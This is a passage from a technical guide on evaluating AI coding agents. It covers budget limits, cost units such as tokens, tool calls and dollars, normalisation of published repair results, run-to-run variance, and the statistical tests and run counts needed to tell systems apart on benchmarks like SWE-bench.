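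Gao and Peng set a step limit and told the agent after each step how many steps it had left. With the limit at the 75th percentile of each model's own step count, costs fell by 24% to 68% and the share of tasks solved changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved slightly more tasks at 68% lower cost. With a much tighter limit, Gemini's score fell sharply, while the scores of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 declined more gradually.

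These results look much better than the loss of 8 to 16 points that Yang and colleagues calculated for the same percentile. The reminders probably explain part of the difference, because the agents in the replayed runs didn't know a limit was coming and couldn't hurry. But the models and scaffolds also differed, and Gao and Peng gave the agent up to three tries to produce a patch. They call the result pass@1, although a task could use up to three times the stated number of steps.

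A model that is given its budget limit may still plan poorly. In all four environments that Lin and colleagues tested, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. Scaffolds can do some of the planning instead. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a search agent receives a count of its remaining tool calls and adjusts its plan as they run down. After each proposed answer, a checking step decides whether to continue the same search or start again with the remaining budget.

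If an agent is told its limit, evaluators need new runs for each limit they want to test. An agent told it has 250 steps may still be reading files at step 50, while the same agent told it has 50 might already have submitted a patch.

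## Which unit of cost to equalise

Two budgets can be equal in one unit and very different in another. Liu and colleagues, who compared ChatRepair with CodeCorrector, also ran ChatRepair with newer backbones on 211 harder bugs. GPT-5 used 11.1 million tokens and cost about $80, while DeepSeek-V4-pro used 16.2 million tokens and cost about $47. Which model reached a shared limit first would therefore have depended on whether the limit was set in tokens or dollars.

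### Attempts and calls

A limit on attempts counts complete patches. It makes sense when most of the time or effort comes after a patch is generated, such as in running a slow test suite or having a developer review the patch. Both pass@k and the number-of-patch-candidates measure use this unit. It favours systems that put a lot of work into each attempt, because an agent that reads files for fifty steps before submitting a patch uses one attempt, the same as a tool that requests a single line from its model.

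Equalising the number of attempts can badly distort comparisons between backbones. With reasoning switched off, a dollar bought about 1,566 attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 11 with GPT-5 in the runs by Liu and colleagues, so ten attempts would cost about 140 times as much with GPT-5.

Counting model calls accounts for an agent's many steps, but it favours scaffolds that pack more into each call. A scaffold that asks for a diagnosis and a patch together makes one call instead of two, even if the model writes the same text. Calls also vary in length with the reasoning setting. Turning on high-effort reasoning made each ChatRepair call about 13 times as expensive with V3.2, 7.5 times with V4-pro and twice with GPT-5.

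Studies of search agents often limit tool calls instead. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, by Google researchers and others, limits tool calls rather than tokens because tool calls determine how much outside information an agent can gather, and because a suitable token limit is hard to set in advance. A tool-call limit, like a step limit, can affect two backbones very differently. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, a limit of 30 searches stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash on 43% of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 9%. However, Flash didn't catch up when the limit rose to 100, since its score rose by one percentage point and Pro's by two.

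A system's limit also differs from what it spends. The same study ran Gemini 3 Flash in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Raising the limit from 50 to 70 tool calls increased the average token cost from 18.5 to 21.6 cents per task, but the share of tasks solved rose from 36.8% to 63.0%. Two systems with similar average costs may have had very different chances of finishing, so a paper should report both the limit and the amount spent.

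### Four kinds of token

Tokens measure the text that a model reads and writes, and the count doesn't change when a provider changes its prices. This makes them a good unit for comparing scaffolds on one backbone, provided that the paper separates four kinds:

- Input tokens make up the prompt.
- Cached tokens are the part of a prompt that the provider has recently processed and can reuse at a discount.
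- Output tokens make up the reply, and usually cost more than input because the model has to produce them one after another.
- Reasoning (or thinking) tokens usually cost the same as output, even if the user never sees them.

The difference between new and cached input matters most for agents, because many scaffolds send the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of $N$ steps reads

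$$1{,}000 \times \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

tokens. For 50 steps this is 1.275 million, of which only 50,000 are new. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, and the cache works at every step, the input costs as much as 172,500 new tokens. The raw total overstates it more than sevenfold. Matching raw totals would then give such an agent much less money than a system that uses most of its tokens for output.

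Token counts are also hard to compare across backbones because different model families can split the same source file into different numbers of tokens. A token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model, so equal token budgets favour large models that need few tokens. In the ChatRepair runs, a million tokens of input and output combined cost about $7.20 with GPT-5 and $2.90 with V4-pro.

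### Time and arithmetic

Elapsed time matters to a programmer who is waiting for a patch, but equalising it favours systems that can work in parallel. Fifty independent attempts may take little longer than one if the provider runs them at once, whereas each round of a repair loop can start only after the previous round finishes.

As with time limits, the result also depends on how fast and how busy the hardware is. Liu and colleagues report roughly one to three minutes per request without reasoning. With reasoning, a request took about 30 minutes on GPT-5 and 40 to 60 minutes on the DeepSeek models, so three rounds on one bug could take two to three hours on DeepSeek. Evaluators who equalise time should use the same hardware where they can and report how many requests they ran in parallel.

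Arithmetic operations seem to avoid these problems, because they depend on neither prices nor server load. A common approximation for generating or reading $n$ tokens is

$$\text{operations} \approx 2\,N_{\text{active}}\,n$$

where $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for any one token. (The approximation leaves out some work that grows with the length of the context.) But the makers of most leading commercial models don't publish their parameter counts, so outside evaluators can use this unit only for open models.

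Counting operations also favours mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their parameters for each token but must keep all of them in memory. Moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take longer than the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Operation counts alone are therefore a poor guide to how much work hardware can do.

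### Dollars for buyers, other units for researchers

Kapoor and colleagues argue that researchers and buyers need different units. A researcher testing whether a new architecture or training set improves a model should not measure cost in dollars, because prices change and a benchmark result should stay fixed. A large company may also be able to run a model more cheaply because of the company's size rather than the model's design. Researchers therefore usually compare models by parameter count or training compute.

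Price is what matters to a buyer, including any later reduction, and a proxy for it can mislead. Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B with a chart that used active parameters as a proxy for cost. On that chart, the earlier Mixtral 8x7B appears to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 it cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B from the provider Anyscale. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose active parameters because they make its models look better than rivals that use all their parameters for every token.

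The advice to researchers is harder to follow when they compare commercial backbones, whose parameter counts and training computation are usually secret. Most repair papers have an easier task because they compare scaffolds on one backbone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that nearly all the costs in their HumanEval experiment came from GPT-4, so the ratios between the agents' costs would stay roughly the same if its price changed. This is true if the prices of input and output change by the same factor. If only output became cheaper, costs would fall more for an agent that writes a lot than for one that reads a lot.

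A dollar figure also needs the name of a provider, because the same model can have different prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports three prices for one model at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, an aggregator's record of the developer's own price, and the prices of resellers.

### How quickly a dollar figure ages

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. At a 13-fold annual rate, a repair system tested six months after its rival could reach the same score for little more than a quarter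 of the cost, just by using a newer backbone model.

Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only about fivefold a year two years later. The rate also varies by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for MATH 500 and 3.23-fold for AIME 2024.

These figures track the cheapest way to reach a given score with any model. The prices of individual models changed much less. Zhu found that list prices for models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Most of the improvement came from new models that offered more for a similar price. Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task fell. However, the necessary token counts were available for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

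An old dollar figure may still be close to the cost of running the same system, if the provider still sells the model, but it is a poor guide to the current cost of reaching the same accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts beside the dollar figures so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices. Agent evaluations should also report the number of cached tokens.

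### Adding tools to the bill

Tokens leave out what an agent pays for searches, web pages or test runs. Google's search-agent study therefore adds the two kinds of cost:

$$C = C_{\text{tokens}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of one call. The token cost uses separate prices for input, output and cached tokens. The study sets $P_i$ to $0.001 for every search or page visit, an average from its own experiments.

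With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, the plain ReAct agent made 15.6 calls per question on BrowseComp. Those calls accounted for about 1.6 cents of its total cost of 9.9 cents. A version that showed the agent its remaining budget, with a limit of ten calls per tool, made 9.6 calls and cost 6.8 cents. Accuracy was about the same, at 12.6% for the plain agent and 12.8% for the budget-aware version.

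The flat price is a rough assumption, but this result doesn't depend on it. If each call cost a full cent, the totals would be about 24 and 15 cents, so the second agent would still be cheaper. Evaluators can run the same check whenever they are unsure of a tool's price.

For a repair tool, the main cost outside the model is often running the tests. If a test suite takes ten minutes on a machine that costs 30 cents an hour, each run costs 5 cents. An attempt with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning cost about 0.06 cents, so testing the patch would cost nearly 80 times as much as writing it. With GPT-5, at about 9 cents per attempt, testing would increase the cost by a little over half. Leaving out the cost of testing would make a cheap model that tries hundreds of patches look far more economical than it is.

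### Three backbones on 211 harder bugs

Liu and colleagues chose their harder bugs by removing the simplest and most complex kinds, along with bugs that at least five of six earlier combinations of tool and model had repaired. Removing this last group slightly disadvantages V3.2, which had repaired all of those bugs with at least one tool. Each backbone then had up to ten rounds per bug with reasoning off, followed by up to three with reasoning on for the remaining bugs. ChatRepair stopped at the first plausible patch.

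The paper reports repairs per dollar but not total costs. Dividing the number of repairs by the repairs per dollar gives the total. For GPT-5 without reasoning, this is 175 / 2.94 ≈ $59.50. The last column of the table was calculated this way.

| Backbone and rounds | Bugs repaired | Attempts | Repairs per dollar | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 75 | 1,550 | 75.75 | $0.99 |
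| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 64 more | 318 | 23.97 | $2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro, reasoning off | 90 | 1,475 | 4.17 | $21.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro, reasoning on | 81 more | 232 | 3.16 | $25.60 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 175 | 666 | 2.94 | $59.50 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 3 more | 106 | 0.15 | $20.20 |

The $0.99 figure is probably an estimate, because V3.2's attempts per dollar match those from the earlier run on all 640 bugs to two decimal places. Even if the true figure were twice as high, V3.2 would have cost less than $5 in total.

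The GPT-5 row labelled "reasoning off" is also doubtful. GPT-5 wrote about 10,000 output tokens per attempt over the whole experiment, far more than a short C++ program needs, and three-quarters of its cost came from the "reasoning off" rounds. It was therefore probably reasoning in those rounds too, which would explain why turning reasoning on repaired only three more bugs. It is fairer to compare GPT-5's first ten rounds with the full runs of the two DeepSeek models.

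V3.2 repaired 139 bugs for about $3.70, V4-pro repaired 171 for about $47, and GPT-5 repaired 175 for about $60. Each extra repair costs $1.36 when moving from V3.2 to V4-pro and about $3.10 when moving from V4-pro to GPT-5. GPT-5's last three repairs, with reasoning on, cost nearly $7 each. V3.2 repairs about 13 times as many bugs per dollar as GPT-5, but a company that would pay a programmer $50 to fix such a bug should choose GPT-5.

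Repairs per dollar is a misleading score because a system can raise it by giving up early. V3.2 repaired 45 bugs in its first round for about 13 cents, or more than 300 per dollar, but its score fell to 76 after ten rounds and 38 after all thirteen. It would have scored best by making one attempt at each bug and abandoning the 166 it failed to repair. Likewise, a tool that fixed only one trivial bug, for a hundredth of a cent, would outscore every system in the table.

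Liu and colleagues suggest running V3.2 first and sending only its failures to GPT-5. Running V3.2 without reasoning would add $0.99 to the bill but avoid at least one GPT-5 attempt on each of 75 bugs, saving about $6.70.

The experiment ran only three rounds of reasoning attempts, too few to show how many bugs V3.2 could repair with GPT-5's $60. Those rounds repaired 33, 19 and 12 bugs. The remaining $56 would buy about 92 more attempts on each of the 72 bugs that V3.2 hadn't repaired. If each later round repaired 60% as many bugs as the one before, V3.2 would end with about 157 repairs, well below GPT-5. If each repaired 14% of the remaining bugs, as the third round did, V3.2 would repair nearly all 211. The data fit both assumptions. At 40 to 60 minutes per request, 92 more rounds would also take 60 to 90 hours per bug.

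### Normalising a published table

Putting a published table on a common basis starts with recovering the attempts, tokens and prices behind each result. A reader can convert ratios such as repairs per dollar back into totals and use a second ratio as a check. For GPT-5, dividing 666 attempts by 11.19 attempts per dollar also gives $59.50. If a paper gives tokens but no costs, the reader can calculate the cost by multiplying the number of each kind of token by its price on a stated date. If it gives only a limit and a stopping rule, the number of bugs repaired in each round is often enough to estimate the attempts.

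The next step is to choose a unit that suits the question and a budget within the range each system covered. The table below does this for the ChatRepair runs, on the assumptions that all of a backbone's attempts in the same reasoning mode cost the same and that a partly completed round succeeds at that round's average rate.

| Shared budget for all 211 bugs | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-pro | GPT-5 |
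|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds, reasoning off | 75 | 90 | 175 |
| $3.66 | 139 | about 37 | about 20 |
| $47 | not measured | 171 | 171 to 175 |

GPT-5 ranks first when rounds are equal and last when the budget is $3.66, which would pay for it to attempt only 41 of the 211 bugs. The bottom row also weakens the case for V4-pro as a cheaper alternative to GPT-5 with nearly as many repairs. GPT-5 had already repaired 171 bugs after five rounds, for about $43, so with a five-round limit it would have matched V4-pro's repair count for about $4 less.

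V3.2 has no result at $47 because its run ended at $3.66. Its 139 repairs are a reasonable lower bound at that budget, since spending more needn't undo any of them, but the table can't show whether V3.2 would overtake the other two. Many papers give only a final total, with no results by round, so results at a smaller budget can't be worked out either. If no budget lies within the range that both systems covered, the normalised table should mark their results as not comparable at equal cost.

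## How large a difference must be to exceed chance variation

Two systems with the same budget can still get different scores by chance, because an agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time it runs. At a shared budget of $47, GPT-5 repaired at most four more of the 211 harder bugs than DeepSeek-V4-pro. To judge a gap like this, a reader needs to know how much a single system's score usually differs between two runs.

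### Ten runs of the same system

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, which the researchers wrote so that no model could have trained in it, and R2E-Gym, in which DeepSWE-preview had trained. Each combination ran at the model's recommended temperature and at 0. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. The table gives the mean share of tasks solved and the standard deviation of the ten scores, in percentage points.

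| Model and temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst runs of each configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The widest range was for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. Someone who ran this system once could have reported any score in that range.

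DeepSWE-preview's 11-point drop in nano-agent at temperature 0 is about 11 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. Devstral-2's scores at its two temperatures did not differ significantly in either scaffold.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs for any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and for four of them the variation increased. The scores that a model gives to tokens change slightly from run to run, so runs can differ even at temperature 0, where in theory they should be identical.

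The changes start with rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Rounding makes results inconsistent here only when the order of addition changes. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the programs running on the chips add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Batch size varies with server load, and Willison quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab who consider this variation the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent replies. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost the same score comes first.

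In an agent, one changed token can alter the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference between two runs was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature only delayed the split.

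Evaluators who host a model can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, such as the server described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). This makes a run repeatable, but its score can still be lucky or unlucky, because a trivial change to the prompt could have led the agent to take different steps.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, a truly deterministic run at temperature 0 would turn each chance into 0 or 1. This would eliminate the variation between runs but triple the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run would stay at 1/4, and repeated runs could no longer reduce it.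 DeepSWE-preview would also have performed much worse at temperature 0.

### How many runs it takes

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs $n$ each system needs for a test to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between their average scores:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The usual choices are $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, so two equal systems appear different 5% of the time, and $z_\beta = 0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the median in the study, detecting a difference of 2 points requires $2(2.8 \times 1.5 / 2)^2 \approx 8.8$ runs per system, which rounds up to nine. Detecting a difference of 1 point requires 36 runs per system, and 5 points requires two.

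Many papers report only one run of each system. With the same standard deviation, the gap between two single runs has to exceed $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 4.2$ points to be significant, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

The threshold is lower for today's best systems, because the score of a system that solves nearly every task can't vary much between runs. If a system solves a share $s$ of $N$ tasks, and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score between runs is at most $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$. At 97% on 500 tasks, this is 0.76 points, and the threshold for a difference between two such systems is at most 2.1 points.

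An evaluator who has run each task at least twice can make a better estimate from the results:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{pass@}2 - \text{pass@}1}{N}}$$

The numerator is the average chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds, so tasks that the system always or never solves add nothing to it. This estimate can differ a lot from the spread of a few total scores. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.49 points across six runs on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and describes the variance as relatively low. But its pass@1 of 17.94% and pass@2 of 23.89% imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the six totals probably fell close together by luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also finds that results for individual tasks give a much more accurate estimate than the totals.

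### Reporting the best of several runs

If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the highest score from ten runs of one system overstates its average score by about 2.3 points. Picking the best of ten equally good settings produces the same bias. The bias is 0.8 points for the best of two runs, 1.3 for the best of three and 1.7 for the best of five.

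The scores Bjarnason and colleagues collected are consistent with this. They were roughly normal in 11 of the 12 configurations, although ten runs are too few for a strict check. In R2E-Gym, the best of the ten runs was 2.1 to 2.9 points above the mean for every model and temperature. If two systems are equally good, the best of ten runs of one will beat a single run of the other about ten times in eleven. Papers should therefore report the mean of all the runs as the score.

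Keeping the best attempt is reasonable when the user receives that attempt. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and they estimate that telling the agents apart would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Yet choosing the best of three programs on one set of flights, after rejecting those that broke the data rules, reliably gave a better program for flights the agents had never seen. The user can keep using a good program, even though a lucky benchmark score is a poor guide to the agent's next run.

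### Comparing systems task by task

The nine-run calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. For a claim that one system is better at fixing bugs in general, the choice of tasks also adds chance variation, because a different 500 might have suited the other system. Running both systems on the same tasks and comparing them task by task removes part of this uncertainty, since a hard task lowers both scores.

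Miller's formula for the number of tasks $n$ includes both sources. If each system runs $K$ times on every task, detecting a difference $\delta$ takes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between runs on a single task. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the systems' success probabilities varies from task to task:

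$$\omega^2 = \text{Var}(x_A) + \text{Var}(x_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are those probabilities. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance. A paired comparison subtracts it, which helps when both systems find the same tasks hard.

Two systems that resemble DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym might each solve about a third of 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The variance between runs on a single task would then be about 0.11, as would the variance of the success probabilities between tasks. Without pairing results by task, an evaluator could not reliably detect a 5-point difference on these 500 tasks, however many times each system ran. Two runs of each system are enough if the evaluator pairs the results and the two systems' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.8. Detecting a 2-point difference with pairing requires a correlation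 above about 0.89. Below that, the evaluator needs more tasks, regardless of the number of runs.

Pairing doesn't reduce the variation between runs, so a fixed set of tasks still needs nine runs. It reduces the number of runs needed only when the claim extends beyond those tasks and the two systems tend to succeed on the same ones. The saving in tasks can be large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models on an older leaderboard, the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test.

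With one run of each system, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the tasks on which the systems agree and counts those that only A solved ($b$) and those that only B solved ($c$). If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the gap is significant when roughly

$$|b-c| > 1.96\sqrt{b+c}$$

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists pairs of agent versions that disagree on about 12% to 28% of SWE-bench tasks. On 500 tasks, a difference between two versions must be larger than 3.0 percentage points at the lower disagreement rate, and 4.6 at the higher, to exceed chance variation.

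Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied the test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026. It separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs among the top thirty entries. The median gap between neighbours was one task, but they disagreed on a median of 61 tasks, and with that many disagreements the test needs a gap of about 15 to separate a pair. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. Dropping the tasks that all or none of the leading systems solve makes the gaps look wider but separates no more pairs, because the test already ignores those tasks.

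A lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant on this test, however many tasks the two systems disagree on. Even if every disagreement favours the same system, five disagreements give a p-value of 0.06 and six give 0.03. GPT-5's lead of at most four bugs over DeepSeek-V4-pro is therefore too small, and so is the three-task gap between the top two models on the Vals AI leaderboard, if each score comes from one run.

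Many papers don't publish results for individual tasks. For these, Wang suggests $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$ as a rough standard error for the paired difference between two systems with similar scores, where $s$ is the score and $N$ is the number of tasks. For systems that solve about 60% of 500 tasks, the gap would have to be more than 4.3 points to exceed chance variation.

### Paying for repeated runs

Detecting a 1-point difference by running each of two systems 36 times on 500 tasks takes 36,000 agent runs. At $7.51 per task, the cost of Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in the Artificial Analysis index, these runs would come to about $270,000. Nine runs of each system would still cost about $68,000.

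Several current benchmarks use only three to five runs. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each coding task. Senior SWE-Bench moved to three trials per model in July 2026 to reduce variance (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Senior SWE-Bench reports both pass@3 and pass^3, the probability that all three attempts succeed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that official entries to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must run every task five times. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. An official entry therefore takes 445 runs, fewer than a single pass over SWE-bench Verified.

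For the same number of attempts, adding tasks reduces the standard error more than repeating a small benchmark does. With the variances from the DeepSWE-preview example, five runs on 89 tasks give a standard error of about 3.9 points for a system's score, while one run on 445 tasks gives about 2.3. Wang also criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for error bars that include variation between runs but not variation from the choice of tasks.

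Repeated runs help more when comparing two systems on the same problems than when scoring one system alone. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 short programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed every time or failed every time, so even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the error bar on the median model's score by only 14%. In a paired comparison, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so variation between runs makes up more of what is left. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing alone lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8, and that averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

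Evaluators could also make room for repeated runs by dropping tasks, but this works badly on the main repair benchmarks. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) tested how small a random subset of each benchmark could be and still lead to nearly the same conclusions as the full set. The subset had to include 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons undecided.

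In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) spend a budget of 1,100 runs on 880 coding tasks by running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs nearly always agree, that is evidence that further runs would change the score little. On LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower error bars than spreading the 1,100 runs at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These error bars cover only the variation between runs on the chosen tasks. The same split on SWE-bench Verified would take 625 runs per system, a quarter more than a single pass.
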